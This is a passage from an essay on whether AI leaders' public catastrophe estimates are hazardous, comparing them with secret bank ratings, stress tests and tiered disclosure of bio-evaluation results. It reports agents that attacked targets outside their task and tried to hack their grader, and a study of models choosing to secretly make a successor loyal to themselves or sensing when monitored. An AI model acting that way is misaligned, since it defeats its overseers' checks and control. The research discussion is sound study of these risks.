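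It is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that warnings are a form of advertising. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) reports that the White House and critics of the industry questioned the motives behind the September warnings. If talk of catastrophe attracts investors, companies have a financial reason to publish frightening estimates, and a leader who kept quiet to avoid a race would be giving up money.

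### One more estimate after 169 million views

Attention hazards shrink as a subject becomes familiar, though perhaps not to nothing. Suppose that each widely reported warning reaches a random 30% of the people who might join the race. The first warning informs 30% of them. By the tenth, 96% have already heard, and it informs only about 1%:

0.7^9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.012

Real audiences overlap more than this, because people who follow the news see most of the warnings and other people see few of them. Even fewer people would then learn of the danger from the tenth warning.

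Bostrom thought that discussing an idea that is already public can do further harm by making it more prominent, and he suggested the "buzz" around an idea as one measure of its potential. Coxon's posts are a good example. Little in them was new, and according to The Next Web, the week stood out more for the size of the reaction and the seniority of the people who joined in than for the argument. Yet the public still paid attention. By paddo's calculation, the posts had 28 times as many views as those in which Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, announced his resignation in 2024. That implies about 6 million views for Leike's posts.

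A first estimate from a chief executive who had never given one might well make headlines, but it would be hazardous only if it changed what someone does. Joining the race takes billions of dollars, and people with that much to spend on AI already follow the industry's revenues, chip orders and published test results. A minister who has ignored all of that is unlikely to start a national programme because Altman puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%. Al-Qaeda was in a very different position in 1999, because it had apparently overlooked a weapon it could pursue for a few thousand dollars.

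If leaders keep repeating alarming figures and nothing terrible happens for ten years, voters may stop listening just as the danger becomes serious. This is a reason to state the time span and uncertainty with each figure, which would improve any estimate.

### Praise of AI's power

AI companies constantly publicize how powerful their products are. In the week before Coxon resigned, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model heralded as a "generational leap" towards AGI. OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, spoke openly that week of AGI's arrival. On the Sunday, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of creating an automated "research intern". On the Tuesday, it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Axios described all this in the same article as the warnings.

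These announcements are far more useful to anyone deciding whether to join a race than an executive's opinion about extinction. They show that a particular thing works, which raises a rival's q to 1, and that it is valuable. The news about the research intern is especially useful to competitors, because AI that speeds up AI research would let one company get far ahead of the others. Praise also leaves out the part of a warning that might make a government hesitate, so in the table it moves the government from staying out to racing and gives it no reason to move back.

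Companies have good reasons to announce what their models can do, because customers and the people who defend against misuse need to know. But if a company makes these announcements while withholding its leader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe because talk of AI's power feeds a race, it is withholding the less hazardous of the two.

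## Judgments that can help bring about what they predict

US bank examiners give each bank an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which the bank may not publish. Much of the evidence behind the score is public, because banks publish their accounts. Anthropic does the opposite with software flaws, publishing totals and withholding the details. Bank scores are a serious counterexample to the idea that only details can be hazardous.

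### The secret score

The score summarizes ratings of six things, whose initials spell the system's name, CAMELS: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), regulators disclose the ratings to the bank's directors and senior managers. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) calls them "highly confidential" and says they cover more than 8,500 institutions.

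On 4 December 2026, FFIEC (2026), the council of regulators that maintains the system, announced the system's first comprehensive revision in 30 years, partly to make the ratings more transparent. The May proposal sought to do this by giving banks clearer criteria, without making their scores public. The revision keeps the system's basic structure, and each agency still has to adopt it. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, will use the existing version until then.

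Banks may not disclose even a good score. Some insurers used to ask for a bank's score before they would insure its directors against lawsuits, and in a joint advisory, OCC (2005) and other agencies reminded banks that the law almost always prohibits sharing it. OCC (2019) later warned that unauthorised disclosure could bring criminal penalties. It makes sense for the ban to cover good scores too, because if banks with a 1 or a 2 could publish their scores, customers would infer that the banks that stayed silent had worse ones.

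The 2005 advisory justifies the ban by citing regulations that make the examination report the agency's property. The usual economic argument for secrecy is that a bad score could start a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money before the bank runs out.

### A run on a small bank

Suppose 100 depositors each have 1 in a bank, which has lent all the money out. The loans will eventually bring in 110, so the bank can repay everyone if they wait. But if it has to sell all its loans in a hurry, it will get only 70. Each 1 that it pays out early therefore costs it 110/70, or about 1.57, of later income. If n depositors withdraw early, the bank has this much left for each of the others:

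(110 − 1.57n) / (100 − n)

The bank can repay the others in full as long as this is at least 1. That holds for up to 17 early withdrawals, and an 18th makes the bank insolvent.

| Depositors who try to withdraw early | What each of them gets | What each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.70 on average | – |

In the last row, the first 70 people in the queue get all their money and the other 30 get nothing. Someone who stayed at home while everyone else queued would also get nothing.

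Now suppose the examiners publish a score of 4 for this bank. Someone who has read the accounts may think the examiners are wrong, but also has to consider what the other depositors will do. Say that moving an account costs 0.02 in time and trouble. If there is a probability r that everyone else will run, withdrawing is the better choice when

r × 0.70 > 0.02

This is true whenever r is above about 3%. A depositor who is 95% sure that nobody else will panic should still withdraw. If enough depositors reason this way, the bank fails and the examiners seem to have been right, although the bank would have survived if they had kept quiet.

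The published score includes no instructions and no information about the bank's loans, and nobody in the example is malicious. Depositors would also learn something new from an official verdict. The regulators' review of academic research found that the ratings contain information not readily available from public sources. One of the studies they cite found that the ratings revealed more about which banks would fail than balance-sheet figures alone did.

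Most real depositors have less reason to run than the ones in the example, because the US government insures deposits up to $250,000. For companies with millions in one account, most of the money is uninsured, and they can move it in minutes. American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think* notes that analysts have long argued for publishing the ratings, and that outsiders already try to work them out by imitating the examiners' method or looking for clues. But a consultant's guess is much less likely than an official rating to make thousands of depositors act at once.

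The same score can help prevent a failure if only the bank's directors and regulators see it. Directors who learn that their bank has a 4 can raise money or stop making risky loans, and regulators can restrict what the bank does. Some research cited in the Federal Register notice found that lending grew much more slowly at banks whose ratings had fallen. Some of the loans those banks didn't make would have been good ones, but slower lending gives a bank time to recover, which a run would take away.

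### Stress tests

The US government does publish another kind of verdict on banks, the results of a yearly stress test in which the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, estimates how large banks would cope with an imaginary recession. The June 2026 results were good. The banks' combined capital, which absorbs their losses, fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

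A poor stress test result is less likely than a poor examination score to start a bank run. The stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession, while an examination score of 4 means the bank is in trouble now. The Federal Reserve also uses stress test results to set how much capital each bank must hold, so a poor result normally leads to a higher requirement. Depositors who know this have less reason to expect others to panic.

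However, all the large banks passed again in 2026, so this is weak evidence of how depositors would react to bad news. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, considers the tests increasingly hollow. He would prefer regulators to use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

In bank stress tests, the method has been more sensitive than the results. A bank that knew exactly how the Federal Reserve would calculate its losses could favour loans that the calculation treated leniently. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) nevertheless recommended publishing the models for public comment. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, this would include the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons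 for them.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the final stress test rules by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will now ask for public comment on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 adds in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report, that the averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has been able to comment on.

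Banking groups, which had sued in December 2024 for more transparency and a part in the rule-making, welcomed the result. Michael Barr, the one governor who voted against the rules, thought they would significantly weaken the tests and so make banks less able to withstand a crisis. The dispute is partly about whether outsiders will use the information to correct the models or to get around them. The banks that need to check the reasoning are largely the same ones that could exploit it, so regulators couldn't solve the problem by showing the models only to trusted readers.

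### When a judgment can fulfil itself

A self-fulfilling judgment is one whose publication makes the outcome it predicts more likely. Bank runs suggest that a judgment can fulfil itself quickly only if it is new to the people who hear it, they can act on it at once, and their action helps cause the outcome.

| Published judgment | Can the audience act at once? | Would its action cause the outcome? | Is the judgment new? |
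|---|---|---|---|
| A bad bank examination score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A flood warning | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI leader's 25% estimate of catastrophe | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no |

These conditions are not enough by themselves. A stress test result can meet all of them and still give depositors no good reason to withdraw their money. But if a judgment clearly fails one of them, the comparison with a bank run is weak.

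An AI leader's overall estimate does badly on all three. Nobody who hears Amodei's 25% estimate can immediately make a superintelligence escape human control. Some people might panic or sell shares, and critics of such warnings can reasonably raise those harms, but neither is the catastrophe Amodei was estimating. A race between AI companies is more like a bank run, because each company's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. But building a competing system takes years, and the companies have already been hearing such estimates for years.

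A pessimistic estimate could come true more slowly through its effect on the companies' own staff. If the most careful researchers decide that catastrophe is coming whatever they do, they may leave, and the remaining developers may take more risks. Coxon did leave the industry, though he also used his departure to call for restraint. An estimate of 25% gives a researcher more reason to stay than one of 99%, because it leaves a good chance of avoiding catastrophe.

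#### Allowing for the effect of the estimate

A leader who thinks that publishing an estimate will change the risk can allow for this in the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe would be 30% if the leader said nothing, and that every 10 percentage points in the published estimate would frighten people into enough caution to reduce the risk by 2 points. If the leader publishes an estimate of p, the risk becomes

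0.30 − 0.20p

For the estimate to be accurate once people have reacted to it, this has to equal p, so the leader should say 25%.

Now suppose warnings raise the risk instead, by encouraging recklessness. The risk would be 20% if the leader kept quiet, and every 10 points in the published estimate would add 2 points. The risk after publication is then 0.20 + 0.20p, so the accurate estimate is again 25%. We therefore can't tell from the estimate alone whether publishing it lowered the risk by 5 points or raised it by 5.

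The bank case is harder because more than one forecast can come true. If the examiners publish a 5% chance of failure and everyone stays calm, 5% may be right. If they publish 60% and everyone rushes to withdraw their money, the bank is almost certain to fail, so a forecast of 100% would also have come true, like the 5% forecast. An AI leader would face this problem only if a modest change in the estimate could produce a very large change in what people did.

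A more specific prediction from an AI leader could be as dangerous as a bank score. Suppose a chief executive announced a 40% chance that criminals using AI would empty the accounts of a named bank that week. Customers would withdraw their money at once, and the bank might fail without any attack. The leader should warn the bank and its regulators privately first. Unlike an overall estimate, this prediction has a target and a deadline, and customers can act on it. Saying "I think criminals may empty that bank this week", without the 40%, would have much the same effect.

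### Whether predictions of hostile AI make AI hostile

One proposed way for pessimism to fulfil itself is specific to AI. The text that language models learn from includes decades of stories, essays and research papers about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model later trained to act as an AI assistant might behave as that writing suggests an AI would. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that an AI system doesn't do what people intend.

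A prediction of AI disaster has its most important effect on the models trained on it, because a powerful model that learned hostility from its training text could cause the disaster directly, which a worried newspaper reader could not.

#### Training models on different stories

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by building several language models that differed only in what they had read about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The basic training text was about 550 billion tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. The experiment compared four versions:

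- an ordinary model, trained on the text as it was
- a filtered model, trained after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000
- a model with extra negative text, in which about 1% of the training material consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving badly
- a model with extra positive text, in which about 1% consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well under pressure

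Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents as news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on.

Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting. In one scenario, drawn from a forecast called *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team left the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to unfamiliar situations.

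| Model | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented text | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra negative text | 51% | 40% |
| Extra positive text | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results support Turner's worry, since removing ordinary writing about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. Adding more negative text had much less effect, raising the rate by 6 points in the situations the documents covered and not at all in the others. Perhaps the ordinary text was already so negative about AI that adding more made little difference. Adding positive text reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, even though those documents often described the bad option before the AI rejected it.

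These figures are for models straight after pretraining. The team then gave all four models the same further training to make them useful and safe assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with extra positive text. The model with extra negative text also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later. But when they added the negative text only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

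The experiment is good evidence that writing about AI can affect how a small model answers questions about what an AI would do. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful model would do over a long task, because the questions had only two answers and the models were too weak to carry out the plans they chose. The team also couldn't afford to repeat each training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The safety training was simpler than what the leading companies use.

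#### How much one estimate would add

Even if the effect is just as strong in the largest models, a leader's percentage estimate would add very little to it. If a chief executive's new estimate led to 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, they would total 10 million tokens. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of extra negative text, 550 times as much, to get their 6-point increase. Leading companies also train on far more text than Tice and colleagues did, so the articles would be a much smaller share of the total. Nobody yet knows whether the effect depends on the amount of negative text or its share of the total, but the articles would add little by either measure.

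An estimate also gives a model very little to imitate. Each invented document in the experiment described what an AI did in a particular situation and why. Amodei's statement, "I think there is a 25% chance that things go really badly," doesn't describe an AI doing anything, and his figure seems to include harm done by people. A detailed story about an AI hiding its plans from its developers is much more like the experiment's documents.

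Technical details may be even more dangerous. Tice and colleagues think developers may need to remove detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model that had read them might work out when it was being watched. Such discussions are hazardous detail in the usual sense, except that an AI, rather than a person, might misuse them.

#### Changing the training instead of the conversation

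Turner thinks developers should change how they train their models, and he does not want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions. He doubts that self-censorship could make a noticeable difference among the trillions of other tokens in the training data. He accepts that public discussion would do some harm if the effect turned out to be strong and most developers did nothing about it. He also thinks much speculation about doom is misleading and poor, but treats that as a separate complaint.

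The experiment gives some support to this remedy. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding positive text only late in training, so a developer could improve an existing model without starting again. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Silence would also come too late, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* and everything written about HAL since then are already in libraries and on the internet. Developers would have had little reason to look for the problem if nobody had told them that AI might turn against people.

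Unlike bank regulators, who can't control what depositors read, AI developers choose the text their models are trained on. A chief executive worried about how an interview might affect the company's next model could have engineers leave the interview out of the training data. The company couldn't make its rivals do the same, but it could publish the positive documents for them to use, as Tice and colleagues did.

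## Statements that fall between a method and a number

Most of what company leaders say about AI's dangers is more specific than a bare percentage but less specific than a method for causing harm. A forecast that criminals will empty one named bank this week is much more dangerous than a 25% estimate of catastrophe, though neither contains a method. The case for withholding methods applies to only some of the statements in between.

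### Eight ways to report one finding

Imagine a company that has not yet released its newest model. In a confidential test, the model guided people with no laboratory training through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. The chief executive could tell the public about the danger in any of these ways, from the most specific to the least:

1. The procedure: the model's instructions, printed in full.
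2. A test score: "The model answered 81% of our virology questions correctly, and human experts averaged 45%."
3. A named capability: "It can teach an untrained person to carry out this step with this virus."
4. The type of threat: "AI is making biological attacks easier."
5. An expected date: "By the end of next year, models that anyone can download will make biological attacks much easier."
6. A probability split by cause: "I see a 12% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, made up of 8% from losing control of AI, 3% from engineered disease and 1% from everything else."
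7. An overall probability: "I see a 12% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years."
8. "I am worried."

| Statement | Usable for harm? | New to likely misusers? | Unnecessary for the public purpose? | More harmful than useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test score | Slightly | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Named capability | Depends on the audience | Yes | Partly | Yes, as worded |
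| Type of threat | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Expected date | Slightly | Partly | No | Usually not |
| Probability split by cause | Hardly | Partly | No | No |
| Overall probability | No | Hardly | No | No |
| "I am worried" | No | No | Mostly, because it is so vague | No |

The procedure meets all four tests and should stay secret. The test score is nearly as specific but much safer to publish, because nobody can use a figure like 81% to make anything. A high score might attract thieves, but officials need the comparison with human experts to judge how serious the danger is. Companies already publish results like this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three unusually detailed examples from spring 2025, the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

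A breakdown of the score could be more hazardous than the average. Suppose the test covers five stages of the work, and the model scores 95%, 90%, 85%, 75% and 60% on them. The average is 81%, but someone who saw all five figures would know which stage still needed a human expert. The company could give the breakdown to government scientists and publish only the average.

The danger of naming the capability depends on who hears about it. A state weapons laboratory that can already carry out the step gains nothing. A skilled group that had doubted whether AI could help now has a reason to try. Untrained people can't use the information until the model goes on sale, but then they know which product to use and what to ask it for. But companies that sell DNA need to know which virus is involved so that they can watch for suspicious orders.

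The chief executive should therefore tell those companies and the relevant officials which virus and which step are involved. The chief executive could tell the public that the model helps untrained people do work with viruses that used to require a specialist. That statement would still encourage some skilled groups, as the bird flu results might have, but without it officials would struggle to explain why they wanted new precautions.

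#### The industry's own scheme

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading AI companies, proposed three levels of disclosure for biology tests.

| Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, a harmless sample task, main findings and limitations |
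| Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies | Full descriptions of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results |
| Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The main findings include a general level of risk, such as "medium" or "high". A company could share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

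These levels can change with the results. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only a summary, such as the overall risk level. So even then, the industry's scheme leaves room for publishing an overall verdict on that model. The scheme doesn't cover a leader's opinion about the future of AI.

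The Forum also reports that some experts want extra openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If companies followed both suggestions, they would publish long reports after good results and short ones after bad results, and readers would soon learn that a short report meant a bad result. A company could avoid this by deciding how much to publish before it runs the test. It would then have to publish less than it could after a good result, or more than it would like after a bad one.

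### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 contains a real statement from the middle of the list. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He named a threat, a timeframe and a scale of damage, but gave no probability or method.

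He based the warning on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that AI's abilities were growing faster and faster.

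Criminals could learn little from this. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers at Google and Anthropic had just described several cases in which hackers, some working for governments and others for money, used swarms of agents. The idea was therefore not new to the people most likely to misuse it, and it was not a method. But network operators and legislators could use the date.

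Security experts disagreed about whether the warning was realistic. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could cause "many billions in damage today", because they would only need to break into a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. The model's supplier can cut the attackers off, and if they use a free model, they still have to pay for the computing. This is a strong objection to a swarm run by criminals on a budget, unless the swarm steals its computing power as it spreads.

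Madduluri was defending the claim about the scale of the damage, and Dhamani was disputing the idea of a complete takeover, so they may not have disagreed much. Dhamani wanted to know what "take over" would mean in practice, and Amodei could have answered that safely. He might have said, for example, that he feared a swarm controlling a tenth of the world's servers for a month. This would not help attackers, and security experts could say more clearly whether they agreed. Leaders can usually be much more precise about the outcome they fear than about how someone could cause it.

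Journalists also shortened the warning. Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, summarized it as saying that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now". ABC7 kept the full range and added that companies might prevent this by spending more time on safeguards. Amodei's dates run from March to September 2027, so people can check his warning against events much sooner than they can check his 25% estimate. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover. If the internet is still working normally in October 2027, he could reasonably reply that swarms had the ability but nobody used it, or that the precautions worked.

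### Whether to keep dates secret

A date can be very useful to people who need time to prepare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government could set up a system for screening DNA orders at a cost of 10, but that this would take 18 months. If AI made bioweapons much easier to produce before the system was ready, the government would expect to lose 100. An official who thinks there is a 5% chance of this happening within 18 months expects to lose 5 by waiting, which is less than the system would cost, so the official waits. If a company leader persuades the official that the chance is 40%, the expected loss rises to 40, and starting at once makes sense.

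A criminal gains less from the same date, because anyone hoping to use a free model will notice when it comes out. A rival company might gain more, because if the leader of a company with an unreleased model brings a forecast forward by three years, competitors may suspect that the model is very good.

In 2019, people interested in AI safety argued online about whether secrecy about such forecasts protects the public or the speaker. A blogger described an AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build it sooner. One of the blogger's colleagues called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

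The blogger thought most people who gave early dates were fooling themselves, not consciously lying, and that the hope of funding encouraged this. In the 1980s, for example, Japan spent heavily on a project to create AI. Alarmed, American companies and the Defense Department started their own research programmes. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get money from the government.

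Defenders of secrecy replied that revealing the reasons for predicting an early date can be dangerous. If researchers expect AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together, explaining this could lead someone to combine them. One defender argued that even a general strategy can reveal technical facts, citing the Space Shuttle. The US government said the shuttle would save money, but the figures didn't support this, so the Soviet Union inferred that it had a secret purpose and built a copy to be ready. If that account is right, it also counts against secrecy, because a more candid explanation might have kept the Soviet Union from building a shuttle it didn't need.

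The organisation in the blogger's story had stated the date openly, so this dispute was mainly about the reasons for it. One participant suggested a compromise in which forecasters would publish their probabilities for different dates, estimate how much of their view rested on arguments they wouldn't share, and publish the remaining arguments for others to check. The participant also pointed out that predictions of this kind are often wrong, and that a rival gains little from reading a mistaken argument. Forecasters who admit they could easily be wrong therefore have a weaker case for hiding their reasons.

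An honest researcher may be unable to explain why an argument is dangerous without revealing it. Critics suggested that the researcher show the argument to someone both sides trusted, who would then tell the sceptics how dangerous it was. A researcher who refused even that would deserve some suspicion.

People can also misread a date as a claim that AGI will probably arrive by then. Someone who prepares for AGI within ten years may think it only 10% likely, much as a patient might start treatment for a serious disease that they probably don't have. A leader can prevent this by attaching a probability to each date, such as 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2035. A participant in the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* would prefer campaigners to talk less about dates, because dates create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of considering the evidence of danger. But an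 official deciding when to begin an 18-month project needs some idea of when AGI might arrive.

### Probabilities split by cause

Two leaders who both put the chance of catastrophe at 12% may be worried about quite different things, and the public can't tell this from the totals. In the invented company, the chief executive attributes 8 points to losing control of AI and 3 to engineered disease. Another leader might attribute 1 point to loss of control and 10 to disease. The chief executive has more reason to want slower development and better alignment, while the other leader has more reason to want DNA screening and strict limits on the biological information models provide.

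One contributor to an AI safety forum has proposed that every AI company publish a page giving separate probabilities for different AI catastrophes. In the contributor's sample page, which uses made-up numbers, the company's leadership puts the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at about 10%. The page also gives a 10% chance of an AI system taking over a large part of the world mostly by itself, and a 3% chance of AI helping terrorists kill more than a billion people.

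The figures for the two causes can add up to more than the total because a takeover need not kill a billion people. They are consistent if, for instance, 7 points of the 10% involve deaths on that scale. A company that defined its outcomes this way would avoid the confusion over what Amodei meant by things going "really, really badly". The sample page also includes a 3% chance that the company's own AI kills more than a billion people within five years, so that readers can see how dangerous the leaders think their own work is. An optimistic company could comply by publishing very low figures, and critics would then have a definite claim to dispute.

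Terrorists couldn't use the 3% to plan an attack. The main hazard would come later, if the company changed one of the figures. Like the invented leader's remark about biology, a sudden rise in the probability for terrorism would reveal more about a secret discovery than the same rise in the total. Updating the figures on a fixed yearly schedule would reduce this hazard.

Forum members discussed a commercial objection. A business might not want to buy from a company that admits to a 10% chance of killing a billion people if a competitor offers a similar product and calls such fears nonsense. Regulators might also be harder on the company that spoke up. One reply was that Amodei had already given a figure of about 25% in public without any obvious loss of customers. Companies could also publish their pages on the same day, although agreeing to do so might raise questions under competition law.

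### The complaint that warnings are too vague

Coxon's critics wanted him to say more. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that his posts were vague and gave the public and regulators nothing easy to act on. He hadn't identified a project that someone could shut down, named leaders who should resign or shared any emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and thought this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

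Forlini also complained that Coxon had suggested no new legislation. That is a little unfair, since he had raised the idea of a temporary ban. Still, she thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything. She disagreed with critics who thought he had done more harm than good.

Most of the evidence she wanted isn't hazardous. An email showing that executives had ignored a safety warning wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and an editor could black out any technical details in it. A confidentiality agreement might still stop a former employee from publishing it.

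People in government responded to the warning even though it was vague. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's posts with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, while the city council considered a package of AI bills.

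This weakens the claim that people can't act on a general warning, but it doesn't address Lorenz's fear of bad policy. Coxon's posts did little to help members of Congress choose among a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a new committee. Some of the politicians were attaching a frightening warning to ideas they already had.

The same complaint applies to company leaders. Sabin noted that Amodei gave few specifics about how a swarm would take over the internet, and the security executive Greg Notch said that anyone can invent "science-fiction plots" if they don't have to show their reasoning. Amodei (2026) had made a similar criticism himself in January, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". A chief executive who asks a whole industry to slow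 down should meet that standard too.

### Being specific without helping an attacker

Leaders can often answer the complaint with an abstracted account, which describes the significance of a finding or incident but leaves out the hazardous detail. The invented company might publish the following: "We asked 40 people without laboratory training to attempt a harmless version of a difficult step in virus research. Of the 20 who used our model, 11 succeeded. Of the 20 who used only the internet, 3 did. We will not release the model until outside experts have tested new safeguards." Legislators could respond by requiring other companies to run the same kind of test, and a terrorist would still not know which step or virus the test involved.

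Amodei's description of the Hugging Face incident is a real example. He explained what the agents did and why it alarmed him without describing the flaws they used. But in that passage he also left out important facts that were safe to disclose, which Sabin supplied. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, and OpenAI had turned off their safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous behaviour. Some readers would find the incident less alarming if they knew that. An account that omits dangerous details is fair only if it still includes the facts that are inconvenient for its argument.

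A company can brief officials confidentially when a finding is too sensitive even for an abstracted account, or so technical that a short version would be useless. Such briefings were in demand in September 2026. The day after Coxon's resignation, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Bernie Sanders would hold one the following week for senators of both parties. In a closed meeting, the invented company could name the virus and explain what it wanted DNA suppliers to do.

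But officials who attend a secret briefing can't fully explain their decisions to voters, and they may hear only the company's side. Few senators could tell whether a biology test was any good. Amodei's plan for slowing AI would help with both problems. He wants outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, to check that the companies keep their safety commitments, and to report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and has committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals do. They could serve as the trusted go-between in the 2019 dispute, because they could see the secret evidence and tell the public whether it supported a company's warning.

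Leaders can also state which evidence they are withholding and why. For the 12% estimate, the invented company's chief executive might say: "About a quarter of my estimate rests on tests that I can't publish because they would help an attacker. A government institute has seen them. The rest comes from public research, which I list here." Readers who distrusted the company could then ignore the quarter based on unpublished tests and judge the rest.

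This reveals slightly more than the number alone, especially if the leader names the field the secret tests belong to. It is usually enough to give the kind of reason, such as danger to the public, a contract, commercial secrecy or legal advice. Few companies would volunteer that they left out a finding because their lawyers objected, so someone who had seen all the evidence would need to confirm the reasons.

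## Published risk ratings with redacted evidence

Every few months Anthropic publishes a rating, such as "low", of the catastrophic risk from its own models and redacts part of the evidence behind it. An outside reader can see the rating, most of the argument for it, and where material was removed. Publishing the rating but withholding the details would make little sense if the rating were as hazardous as the details.

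### What Anthropic must publish and what it may redact

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe it considers, Anthropic must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards. It must also give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. The policy doesn't require a percentage or define a scale for the overall assessment, but it also makes no exception for assessments that might alarm people.

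Anthropic lists four reasons for removing text from the public version, and reserves the right to use others:

- legal compliance, including export controls, national security rules and contracts
- intellectual property, including trade secrets and the technical details of models and training
- public safety, when someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

Export controls and national security rules can also protect the public. But redactions for contracts, trade secrets and privacy have nothing to do with whether a terrorist could use the text. Withholding training methods can protect both the public and the company, because the methods could help a careless developer as well as a commercial rival.

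Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in early 2026, gave two reasons for its redactions. Some text would have made misuse more likely, and some would have revealed commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic repeated both reasons in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can't tell which reason applies to a particular redaction. Like the fourth test, the commercial reason weighs harm against benefit, but the harm is to Anthropic.

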